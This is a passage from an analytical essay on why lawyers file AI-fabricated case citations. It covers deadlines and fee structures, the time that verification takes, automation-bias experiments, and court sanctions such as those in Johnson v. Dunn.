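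Other judges have spared the firm. The Delaware court fined the partner in *Leiske* $2,500 but did not penalise Richards, Layton & Finger, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Rankin took no action against Morgan & Morgan, partly because it had trained its staff not to use the AI tool as Ayala had. It is reasonable to reward firms for training, but this training took place in November 2024 and Ayala filed the fake cases the following January. After the court's order, the firm added a box that users must click to acknowledge that they have to verify the output. The box appears only to the lawyer using the tool, so Morgan and Goody, who signed without reading, would not have seen it.

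## Deadlines, workload and the cost of checking

Lawyers may also skip verification because they have no time for it or because nobody will pay them to do it. Generative AI makes this more likely because a chatbot can write an argument with citations in a minute, but a lawyer reads court decisions no faster than before. An afternoon of checking was a small part of the job when drafting took days. It is now the largest part, so a lawyer who is short of time or money is likely to cut it first.

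AI also changes when lawyers read the cases. In conventional research, lawyers find useful cases largely by reading them, so they have done much of the work of checking that the cases support their points before they start to write. A lawyer who starts with an AI draft has to do that reading at the end, when the deadline is closest and the document already looks finished.

### The verification-value paradox

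Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer at the University of Auckland, set out the best-known version of this argument in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). He starts from the flaws that AI models have no built-in connection to the facts and that users cannot see how they reach an answer. Because lawyers have strict duties of honesty, he argues, efficiency gains will bring "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output, often leaving AI with negligible net value. Austin (2026), in a blog post also called *The Verification-Value Paradox*, expresses this as a formula in which AI's net value equals efficiency gains minus verification costs. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the idea a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review.

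The formula describes lawyers who check, but it may also explain why others don't. A lawyer who skips verification spends no time on it and keeps all the time that AI saved, at least until somebody notices. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that judges, clients and colleagues must then correct or reject the unchecked work. Bloomberg Government reported that five fake citations in one New York case forced a magistrate judge to research lawyer misconduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". Skipping the check can therefore save the lawyer time even when it wastes more time overall.

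*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply published in the legal magazine Slaw, objects mainly that Yuvaraj has no data. He did not time lawyers at work, and he does not show that checking cases found by AI takes longer than checking cases found in other ways. The reply also argues that he treats all tasks alike, when a tool that is no use for legal research may still save time elsewhere on a file. It adds that lawyers have always had to verify the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, even with verification, though it gives no timings for that last claim either.

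The complaint about data is fair, and it exposes an ambiguity in the hypothesis. In the paper's abstract, greater efficiency increases the "imperative" to verify, but in the commentary it increases the cost of verifying. Yuvaraj argues that mistakes cost clients more as people come to trust AI. That makes checking more important, but it does not show that checking takes more hours.

The complaint about lumping tasks together matters less for court filings, because a brief full of citations is core legal work. Leigh Vickery of Level Legal, a legal services company, wrote in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work.

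Another claim in the critique is that many litigators never read the cases they cite, and instead copy citations from old briefs or rely on headnotes, the summaries printed above a decision. If this is true, it would weaken the economic explanation, because these lawyers were not checking before AI either, although the citations they copied at least led to real cases. A reader with more than thirty years in practice replied that they had never seen such conduct. Both the claim and the reply are based only on personal experience.

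### How long it takes to check 30 citations

Rough figures are enough to show which checks a busy lawyer might not have time for. One sanctioned lawyer, resisting a demand for her opponents' legal fees, argued that typing citations into Lexis or Westlaw takes "7.6 seconds, not hours", according to Belanger. Judge Nancy Miller thought this showed "an astounding lack of awareness of counsel's obligations". The argument was also weak because the lawyer had not done this quick check on her own citations.

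Typing in 30 citations at 7.6 seconds each takes just under four minutes. If reading each case takes 15 minutes, a support check on the same brief takes 7.5 hours, nearly 120 times as long. The table adds two intermediate checks. All the times except the 7.6 seconds are assumptions.

| Check | Time per citation | Time for 30 citations | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in the citation | 7.6 seconds | 3 minutes 48 seconds | Citations that lead nowhere |
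| Typing it in and comparing names, court and date | 1 minute | 30 minutes | Invented cases |
| Searching the decision for the quotation | 3 minutes | 1.5 hours | Invented cases and false quotations |
| Reading the decision | 15 minutes | 7.5 hours | All of these, and cases that do not support the point |

Even at five minutes a case, the support check would take two and a half hours. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* estimates that checking 25 citations from an AI tool could take eight hours or more, or at least 19 minutes each.

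Looking up all 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief would have exposed the invented cases in less than half an hour. Finding the other errors, as many as seven, could have required opening every decision, which would have taken almost seven hours at 15 minutes each.

Time pressure therefore plausibly explains why a lawyer misses a misstatement of a real case, but it is a weak explanation for missing an invented one. Almost any lawyer can find half an hour to check that the cited cases exist, even on the day a brief is due. Finding a fake does create more work. A lawyer who discovers late at night that two cases don't exist has to replace them or rewrite the argument, and may first check whether a typing error in the citation is to blame. But a lawyer with no time for that can delete the citation.

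### Lawyers who blamed a deadline

In *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, the lawyer Tae Sture filed a brief that cited two cases that did not exist. A paralegal had drafted it, and Sture filed it at 11 p.m. on the due date without reviewing it carefully. He said the main reason for his errors was that he had only three days to respond to a motion.

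The magistrate judge pointed out that the parties had discussed the same dispute at a conference more than three weeks before the brief was due, so Sture had much longer than three days to research it. Sture also subscribed to Lexis, where checking the citations would have taken "only a few minutes". The court found a nonexistent citation even though it ruled just two days after the last brief arrived. The judge recommended a $7,500 sanction.

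One of Sture's fake cases, "Perry v. City of Indianapolis", came with a real Westlaw number, which leads to a New York case called *Rehal v. Weinstein*. The user therefore has to compare the names as well as type in the citation, but the mismatch would have been obvious within seconds.

A California lawyer named Little said he wrote and finalised a brief in a civil rights case in about three hours over two days, using an AI tool called OpenCase to refine his draft, according to Law360's *Calif. Atty Apologizes, Blames OpenCase For False Citations*. The brief contained fabricated quotations and cited an authority that did not exist. Reading every cited case might well have taken longer than writing the brief, as the economic explanation predicts, but looking up the nonexistent authority would not have taken that long.

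The explanation fits a Michigan case better. The plaintiffs' lawyers, whose account 404 Media published, had about 1,500 pages of exhibits due by midnight on April 4, 2025. They said they lost their internet connection as midnight approached and missed incorrect text that AI had put in the parentheses after five citations, where lawyers describe what a case decided.

The errors closely match those in *Seither & Cherry Quad Cities v. Oakland Automation* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which is apparently the same case. The lawyers cited real cases but quoted or described them falsely. Judge F. Kay Behm found no bad faith and ordered the lawyers to pay $1,485 to cover the other side's costs from the errors. She observed that a reader who recognises a real case may assume its description is accurate too, so these errors attract less suspicion than an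 unfamiliar case name would.

A lawyer in a hurry can easily miss five false descriptions in a long filing, because finding them means opening the cases. The outage happened while the lawyers were preparing to file, so it may explain why a final check failed. It doesn't explain why they had left the check until the final evening.

Rudy Renfer, a federal government lawyer in North Carolina, accidentally overwrote a draft, "felt panicked", had AI rewrite it and filed the result believing he had reviewed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026). He also acknowledged spreading his attention too thinly over several filings, as Syracuse Law Review's *The Risks of AI in the Courtroom* reports. The brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated several decisions, errors one would expect from a lawyer short of time.

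However, some of those errors would have been quick to find. According to the order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Renfer cited *Dow AgroSciences*, a real appeals court decision, for two rulings about evidence that the government agency had not considered. Neither ruling is in the decision. Renfer's brief cited pages 268 to 269, so he could have found the problem by reading those two pages. When a citation gives a page number, partly checking whether the source supports the claim may take only a couple of minutes.

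Lawyers blame deadlines even when they deny using AI. In May 2026 a lawyer in Mississippi told a court that incorrect citations were probably due to tight deadlines, switching between research tools and simple error, according to Mealey's *Attorney Says Simple Error, Not AI, Responsible For Citation Mistakes* (2026). The excuse is hard to assess because lawyers who check their citations have deadlines too. In the Boston University experiment, students said the time limit had made them check less often, which suggests that time does matter.

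### Lawyers who lost access to a database

Some lawyers say they could not check because they had no legal database. A New York lawyer named Feldman (not the Adam Feldman who studied 100 sanctions cases) blamed the sale of Casetext, a legal research service, to Thomson Reuters. He said he had collected many of the problem citations with Casetext in December 2024. When Thomson Reuters merged Casetext into Westlaw, he dropped his subscription because of its "prohibitive cost" and lost access to those cases. Above the Law's *Lawyer Cites AI Hallucinations, Responds With Pretentious Meditation On Nature Of Being* (2025) notes that many lawyers in small and solo practices have objected to Thomson Reuters' prices.

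Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed this as "sound and fury" in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). She thought Feldman must know how to look up a case on Westlaw without AI. He replied in an interview that nobody can verify a Westlaw citation without Westlaw or Lexis, and that he had neither, according to Law360's *NY Judge Wants Atty To Explain Bogus AI Citations*.

Feldman had a point about the numbers Westlaw assigns to decisions that no printed series includes, which are of little use outside a paid database. But citations with these numbers normally also give the court, date and docket number, which a lawyer can use to find the decision in the court's own records. A lawyer who still can't find it can leave it out. Failla reasoned that the errors could not be "inadvertent" when Feldman had chosen not to verify.

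Feldman's later conduct makes cost an even weaker explanation. He kept filing unchecked AI-generated documents despite court orders and the threat of sanctions. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client*, 2026).

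Other lawyers described shorter interruptions. Belanger reported that an Iowa lawyer who had trouble logging in to Westlaw used "secondary AI-driven research tools" instead. The court sympathised with the login problem but still made her choose between a $150 fine and two hours of ethics training, mainly because she had not admitted using AI until the court ordered her to explain. William Panichi, an Illinois lawyer whom courts have sanctioned at least three times, said he had been tempted by AI while "between research software".

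These accounts better explain why a lawyer might use a chatbot for research than why the lawyer doesn't check its output. Many lawyers have free access to a legal research service they could use for checking. One lawyer interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* takes public defence cases and cannot afford Westlaw, but gets Fastcase free through the Washington State Bar. The Alabama lawyer who used Ghostwriter Legal also had Fastcase.

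### Who pays for the check

How a lawyer is paid could affect whether checking seems worth the time. Lawyers who bill by the hour can usually charge for checking, and the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 allows them to bill for time spent reviewing an AI draft. A lawyer on a fixed fee receives the same amount however long the work takes, and a lawyer on a contingent fee receives a share of whatever the client wins. Courts often pay appointed lawyers a flat or capped fee, so hours beyond the cap are unpaid.

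Suppose a lawyer charges a fixed $1,500 for a brief with 30 citations and produces it with AI in three hours, earning $500 an hour. Reading every cited case would take another 7.5 hours and reduce that to about $143 an hour. Checking only that the cases exist would take an extra half hour and reduce it to about $429. A fixed fee therefore gives a lawyer a strong reason to skip reading the cases, but only a weak reason to skip checking that they exist.

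The incentives are less clear under contingent fees. Extra hours bring no extra pay, but a lawyer whose fee depends on winning has more to lose from a bad brief than one who is paid either way. Hourly billing doesn't always reward checking either, since a client can refuse to pay for eight hours of it.

There appears to be no published evidence that the type of fee predicts these failures. The Charlotin database does not record how lawyers were paid. Pfefferkorn found that just over half of the false material came from the plaintiff's side, where contingent fees are common, but she did not look at fees.

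Individual cases are mixed on whether lawyers skip checking for financial reasons. Johnson, the Alabama lawyer, and Howe, the lawyer in *Farris*, were both working at public expense, and the Florida lawyer who hired a paralegal was working for free. But Renfer was a salaried government lawyer, so he would not have lost any fees by reading the cases. Paying for a lawyer's time also evidently does not guarantee that the lawyer spends it on checking. Panichi had defended charging a higher fee because his case was "out of the ordinary in terms of time spent", yet he admitted that he had "barely" done any personal work on the appeal. The court ordered him to give up the $6,925.62 he had received and fined him $1,000.

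A heavy workload does not necessarily lead lawyers to use AI, either. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* cites reports of public defenders with as many as 525 misdemeanour cases each in Utah and up to 1,000 clients in Louisiana. Yet 10 of the 17 people interviewed for the study, nearly all of them current or former public defenders, had not used AI professionally. The sample is small and includes six law professors, but cost, office rules and worries about confidentiality seem to have kept some of the lawyers who most need to save time from using AI.

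### Pressure to show savings

Clients and firms may expect AI to save more time than careful checking allows. Vickery writes that every few weeks somebody asks when AI will "finally shave 20% off our legal bills". In the Above the Law example, AI replaces ten hours of research but the lawyer needs eight hours to check the result. The two hours saved on that task only just meet the 20% target, before counting the time spent writing prompts and editing. A lawyer who had promised a larger saving could deliver it only by checking less or working unpaid.

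Firms that buy AI tools also have a reason to want their lawyers to use them. In a sanctions ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a judge criticised the law firm Burrill Watkins for lacking controls on AI that it "pays for and encourages its attorneys to use". The firm replied that it had no reason to know about the errors and had acted quickly to correct them. But the lawyer at fault was a partner, apparently the Watkins in the firm's name, so he was probably not responding to pressure from more senior lawyers.

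The evidence for such pressure is otherwise mostly anecdotal. 404 Media found that some lawyers blamed their firms' demands for greater productivity, and Vickery works for a company that sells services to law firms and their clients. Neither describes a client or firm that asked a lawyer to skip verification. Pressure from a firm also cannot explain the many cases from solo practices, where lawyers set their own workload and decide how much to check.

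## Automation bias among people who know the risk

Some lawyers who file false citations knew that AI invents cases and had time to check the citations. One possible reason they didn't is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or to stop looking for other evidence. Unlike a lawyer who mistakes a chatbot for a search engine, a lawyer with automation bias may have no false belief to correct, and could explain the danger accurately to a colleague and still file an unchecked draft.

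Courts can't easily observe automation bias, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control when the machine is wrong and count how often people accept its errors.

### Not looking, and looking but accepting anyway

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aircraft cockpits, where automation changed the pilot's job from flying the plane to monitoring a system and stepping in when it failed. Drafting with AI changes a lawyer's job in a similar way, from finding and reading the cases to monitoring a draft that usually looks fine.

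*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the classic account, reviewed experiments on two problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. Complacency means that people stop watching a machine closely, especially when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias, as the paper uses the term, affects decisions. People miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they follow its advice when it is wrong. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

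For a lawyer, this is roughly the difference between never looking up a case and looking it up but relying on it anyway. Most sanctioned lawyers seem not to have looked. In *Mata*, Schwartz looked for "Varghese", found nothing and still cited it. An office rule that requires a printout of every cited case makes people look, but someone who expects a decision to support the brief may still read it that way.

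Trained people can look closely and still be swayed by a computer's ranking. Fingerprint software searches a database and lists possible matches, with the most likely first, and a human operator then compares the prints. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) notes that operators wrongly accept more candidates near the top of the list and wrongly reject more of those further down.

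Competing demands on attention may also explain how a lawyer can work hard on a draft and still miss its errors. Howe, the Kentucky lawyer in *Farris*, spent six hours adding to what CoCounsel had written without discovering that it had misdescribed two decisions. He may have been concentrating on the argument rather than its sources, or he may have decided that the sources did not need reading.

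### A chatbot that was wrong about half the time

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments on "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

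Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o on each puzzle and were free to ignore its answers. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without help. It is more informative to compare their scores with those of the group that had no chatbot, which got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, even though these averages include puzzles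 on which they never opened it. The gap between the accurate and wrong settings gives a Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages, of 0.81. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, and people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it. People with access rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers.

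A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot, but people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), so the limit did not cause the deference. Across all three experiments combined, the time limit lowered the share of the chatbot's errors that people corrected by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

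The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether motivation helps. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot, these participants rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the rest. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Williams explains that appropriate reliance on a tool means both accepting correct output and catching incorrect output. Because both rates improved, the participants had become better at telling good answers from bad ones, not just more suspicious.

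But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants answered correctly.

| Group | Without the chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Online, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Online, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback improved every score, including the score without the chatbot, so participants were evidently trying harder. But compared with working alone, using a faulty chatbot still lowered scores by almost 19 points among motivated participants and about 12 points among unmotivated ones. By this measure, the rewards did not visibly reduce the damage from bad advice, although the online scores without the chatbot are imprecise because each participant solved only one puzzle without it.

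Shaw and Nave always combined the cash with the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which helped. This matters because lawyers get no comparable feedback and learn weeks later, if at all, that a citation was false.

The experiments also did not quite test people who know the risk, because the researchers did not reveal that they had tampered with the chatbot, and someone who had found ChatGPT reliable on similar puzzles had some reason to trust it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, while those who enjoy effortful thinking or did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to. Lawyers reason for a living, so they might do better than the average participant, but the experiments cannot show by how much.

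### Drone targets and faces

In another study, participants did know that the machine could be wrong and had strong reasons to be careful. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated drone warfare in two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants according to the Houston Herald. Participants classified images as civilians or enemy combatants and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds. One experiment found no difference between a physical robot and one on a screen, and the other found that how human the robot seemed had a modest effect.

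The researchers told participants that the robot had limited capabilities and could give wrong advice, UC Merced reports. They also showed participants pictures of innocent civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. When the robot disagreed, participants still changed their choices in most cases, Scientific American reported. UC Merced's *Study*, the university's account of the research, says that about 70% of first choices were right but only about 50% of final ones. Someone who always followed random advice would be right about half the time, and participants did not always follow the robot, so the second figure may be rounded down or cover only the cases where the robot disagreed.

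These participants had no way to check the advice, and the researchers never told them whether their final choices were correct. Someone who is unsure and has no other source of information may reasonably give some weight to a second opinion, even a fallible one. The experiment shows that a general warning and high stakes do not stop people from following bad advice, but not that they would refuse to check it if they could. Without a human adviser for comparison, it also cannot show that coming from a machine made the advice more persuasive.

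Pearson's team at Lancaster University made that comparison by asking 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real photographs or AI-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from humans for some participants and from AI for others. The guidance was wrong for half of the faces in both groups. Participants followed it about equally often, agreeing with it on 48.4 of the 80 faces in the AI-guidance group and 46.9 in the human-guidance group. Their accuracy was also almost identical, at 66% and 67%.

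People in both groups were selective, agreeing with correct guidance on about 76% of faces and with incorrect guidance on about 43%. In earlier research, people without guidance got about 67% of such faces right, so correct guidance raised accuracy by about nine points and incorrect guidance lowered it by about ten. These effects are much smaller than those in the other two studies.

Favourable attitudes to AI predicted worse performance only in the group with AI guidance. Pearson and colleagues used d′ to measure how well people told real faces from synthetic ones. A d′ of zero means someone cannot tell them apart, and a d′ of about 3 means they almost always can. The average in the AI group was 0.87, and the score was 0.19 lower for each additional point of favourable attitude on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that AI guidance may be "uniquely placed" to bias people. The evidence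 for this is weak, because only one of their two attitude scales predicted performance, and finding an effect in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differ.

The main result suggests that people defer to advice in general, not especially to machines. If so, a lawyer who accepts an AI draft without checking it may be making much the same mistake as a partner who signs a trusted colleague's brief without reading it.

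### How a clean record teaches trust

Even a lawyer who starts out careful can become less vigilant with experience. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the citations an AI tool produces is false, and that each brief has 30 citations. A lawyer who checks every citation in 20 briefs has checked 600, and the chance that all of them are genuine is 0.999 to the power of 600, or about 55%. If confirming that the cases exist takes half an hour per brief, the lawyer will more likely than not have checked for ten hours without finding a false citation.

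A run of 600 genuine citations does not establish that the tool is safe, though a lawyer might naturally conclude that it does. If 1 in 200 citations were false, one lawyer in 20 would still see 600 genuine ones in a row, and about one brief in seven would contain a false citation.

| Share of citations that are false | Briefs with at least one false citation | Chance of finding none in 20 briefs |
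|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 55% |
| 1 in 200 | 14% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 15 | 87% | Practically zero |

The calculation assumes that citation errors are independent, but false citations often come in clusters, as in *Wadsworth*, where eight of nine were false. If they always came eight to a brief, the lawyer would have a 93% chance of 20 clean briefs at the same average rate of 1 in 1,000. Clustering therefore makes a tool seem safer for longer and makes the eventual failure worse.

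Real error rates can be far higher than 1 in 1,000. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) checked more than 8,000 case citations in legal documents written by eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT, with 92 documents per model. A citation counted as false if it led to no real case or to a case with a different name. The rate of false citations fell from around 25% in the early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57%, or about 1 in 15, in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models tested also put more citations in each document, which gives a lawyer more to check. OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5.1.

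At GPT-5.1's rate, a lawyer who checked one 30-citation brief would probably have found a false citation, so lawyers who used such a model can't have learned to trust it by checking its citations. The calculation better fits tools that rarely invent cases, which may include some sold to lawyers, though these have much higher measured rates of other errors.

Lawyers can also learn to trust a tool without ever checking it. They hear about an error only if an opponent or a judge finds it, so each false citation that nobody notices looks like another success. Sophie Nightingale, one of the Lancaster researchers, told Scientific American that such users "don't ever get to the ground truth". The Washington lawyer who had never had a problem with the Lexis tool could not tell from experience alone whether the tool was very accurate or whether nobody had caught the errors in the lawyer's filings.

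### What a single lookup would reveal

The experiments are a poor model for catching invented cases because their tasks were difficult. Participants had to solve a puzzle or judge an image, and even people who tried hard often got it wrong. Almost anyone who looks up an invented case will see that it doesn't exist. If automation bias leads lawyers to file invented cases, it probably does so by making them less likely to look the cases up.

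When a filing cites an invented case and the research history shows no search for it, it is hard to tell whether the lawyer skipped the check out of bias or by choice. One lawyer may never think of checking, because the draft looks finished and the next task is waiting. Another may think of it and decide that the citations are probably fine. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention describes the first lawyer. The second took a risk, even if a good record with the tool made the risk seem smaller than it was.

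Bias can more easily affect a check of whether a decision supports a claim than a check of whether the decision exists, because a reader who has just seen a confident summary of the decision may find what the summary led them to expect. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in difficulty for software. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had an automated checker based on GPT-5 look for them. The checker reliably detected nonexistent cases, but it caught only 83.2% of misdescribed cases and 52.8% of wrong page references. The errors that people find difficult may be different.

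Software like this could help catch invented cases, because it looks up every citation even if the lawyer doesn't think to. But the checker's overall scores imply that more than half of its alarms were false, and people who keep getting false alarms may start to ignore them.

Direct evidence about lawyers is very thin, and none of the three studies tested lawyers on legal work. Researchers have measured for decades how often people catch automation's errors in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, but Williams finds no such measurements for legal AI. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) argues that the fluent, human-like output of these tools encourages legal professionals to rely on them too much. This is plausible, but the argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often such overreliance happens.

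Researchers could settle much of this by giving lawyers AI-drafted briefs with planted errors and recording which of the cited cases they opened. This would distinguish lawyers who never opened a misdescribed case from those who opened it and still left the error in the brief. Reminding some of the lawyers to check just before they finished, without changing the penalty for a mistake, would help to separate inattention from choice. The reminder should greatly increase checking among lawyers who had not thought of it, but have much less effect on those who had already decided that it was not worth the effort.

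## The view that lawyers choose not to check, and whether penalties have changed that

Some lawyers may think of checking, decide it isn't worth the effort and file anyway. Many judges assume this is roughly what happened. If they are right, higher penalties should reduce the problem, because lawyers who weigh the risk would have more reason to check.

### The judges' case

The judges' argument starts from the fact that looking up a case takes little time and no technical knowledge. In *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*, an Alabama Supreme Court decision, Justice McCool (2026) wrote that the root of the problem is not AI but "attorney negligence in checking his or her work".

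Lawyers have also had ample warning. Elrod pointed to news stories, training courses, scholarly articles and pleas from judges. Judges often conclude that a lawyer who still files invented cases is reckless, meaning the lawyer disregarded a serious and obvious risk. In May 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court wrote that signing unverified AI citations "shows a reckless disregard for the truth", as quoted in The Law Reporters' *Lawyer Faces Fresh Reprimand Over AI 'Hallucination' Filings as Fallout Widens* (2026).

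William Panichi, the Illinois lawyer who defended a higher fee for an appeal he had barely worked on, fits this view well. He was paid to do the work but let a chatbot do most of it, which is hard to explain as a moment's inattention.

If skipping the check is a choice, it resembles a bet in which the lawyer saves some time and risks a penalty. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $500 an hour. Looking up 30 cases then costs $250 (half an hour), and reading them costs $3,750 (7.5 hours). A check is worth doing if the chance that it prevents a sanction, multiplied by the full cost of that sanction, exceeds the value of the time. The table shows the break-even chance.

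| Full cost of the sanction | Break-even chance for looking up the cases | Break-even chance for reading them |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | Never worth it |
| $5,000 | 5% | 75% |
| $50,000 | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| $500,000 | 0.05% | 0.75% |

At the error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, 87% of 30-citation briefs would contain a false citation. Nobody knows how often courts catch such briefs and penalize the lawyers, but if they did so one time in ten, a lawyer who filed an unchecked brief would have an almost 9% chance of being penalized. Even a $5,000 penalty would then make it worthwhile to look up the cases, though not to read them. A calculated choice not to check is therefore a better explanation for misdescribed cases than for invented ones, unless lawyers greatly underestimate the risk.

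### *Johnson v. Dunn*

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama gave the fullest statement of the judges' view in *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025). Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers, from the 300-plus-lawyer firm Butler Snow, filed two routine motions, one to question Johnson under oath and one to make him hand over information. Johnson's lawyers reported that five citations in the motions appeared to be fabricated. Judge Anna Manasco searched for the citations herself, could not find any of them, and ordered the firm and its lawyers to explain.

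William Cranford drafted both motions. Matthew Reeves, a partner who supervised him, asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two points and added the results without looking them up. Cranford proofread the additions, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not typically check citations his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, approved one motion about 15 minutes after receiving it and did not read the other. Neither Cranford nor Lunsford knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT.

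Cranford and Lunsford relied on a colleague, so the best evidence that a lawyer chose not to check concerns Reeves. In June 2023 the firm had sent all its lawyers an email warning that AI output could look "perfectly researched and logical" and still be wholly inaccurate. Its policy required lawyers to get written permission to use such tools for research and to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves had access to Westlaw, and he admitted that he had known of the restriction and had not complied.

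Reeves may have seen little point in checking because he seems to have been confident about the law already. He had asked ChatGPT for cases to support his points, such as that vague, boilerplate objections are ineffective. The points were correct, and Butler Snow later found real cases for them and argued that this reduced the harm. Manasco called it "pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanction, because doing so would make unverified AI more tempting to lawyers who are "already confident in their legal conclusion".

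Other evidence is more consistent with a lapse. Reeves sent back one set of edits at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. After the hearing, Butler Snow paid for 28 lawyers from another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases the lawyers involved had appeared in since April 2023, and they found no other fabrications. That makes a long-standing habit of filing unchecked AI research unlikely, but it does not show that the team usually checked its citations. Lunsford testified that most of the authorities he and Reeves added came from earlier briefs, and those cases would be real whether or not anyone looked them up again.

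Reeves's later explanation was closer to ignorance. In December 2025, according to The Law Reporters, he told the Oklahoma court that he had not fully appreciated the risk that ChatGPT would support valid points with invented citations. The firm had warned him about much the same risk in its email two and a half years earlier, though he may not have remembered it.

Manasco found the conduct of all three men "tantamount to bad faith". This is weaker evidence about their state of mind than it sounds, because she had few other grounds for sanctioning them. Rule 11 does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, and she doubted that the state's candour rule applied, since it covers only knowing falsehoods. That left the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. A court can infer bad faith from extremely poor conduct without direct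 evidence of what the lawyer was thinking.

She considered fines inadequate for three reasons. Courts had already imposed many, mostly between $500 and $5,000, and she reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be "so many cases to cite". Fines also did not reflect how serious it is to invent legal authority, and they had little effect if the client kept the lawyer. At the hearing, a representative of Alabama's attorney general said that Lunsford remained the office's "counsel of choice".

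Manasco wanted a sanction that would make misusing AI "unprofitable". She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to their licensing authorities. She also gave them ten days to send her order to the client, opposing lawyers and judge in each of their pending cases, and to every lawyer at their firm, Butler Snow. She released two other lawyers, whose names had appeared on the motions without their involvement, and did not sanction the firm because it had taken reasonable precautions. By May 2026, authorities in Texas, Tennessee and Oklahoma had also disciplined Reeves, and the firm's website no longer listed him.

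### The case for milder penalties

Retired judge Ralph Artigliere and law professor William Hamilton argued in *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025) that these sanctions were out of proportion. They agreed that Reeves was wrong, but doubted that even he had acted in bad faith, and stressed that the other two had no reason to suspect AI use. The motions stated the law correctly, and Johnson suffered no harm beyond the work of exposing the citations.

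They also argued that missing a simple safeguard does not by itself show recklessness or gross dereliction. A lawyer may plan to verify citations later and forget under pressure, or colleagues may each assume that another has done it. This is a good objection, because people often forget easy tasks. It is less persuasive for Reeves, who also ignored the requirement to ask permission.

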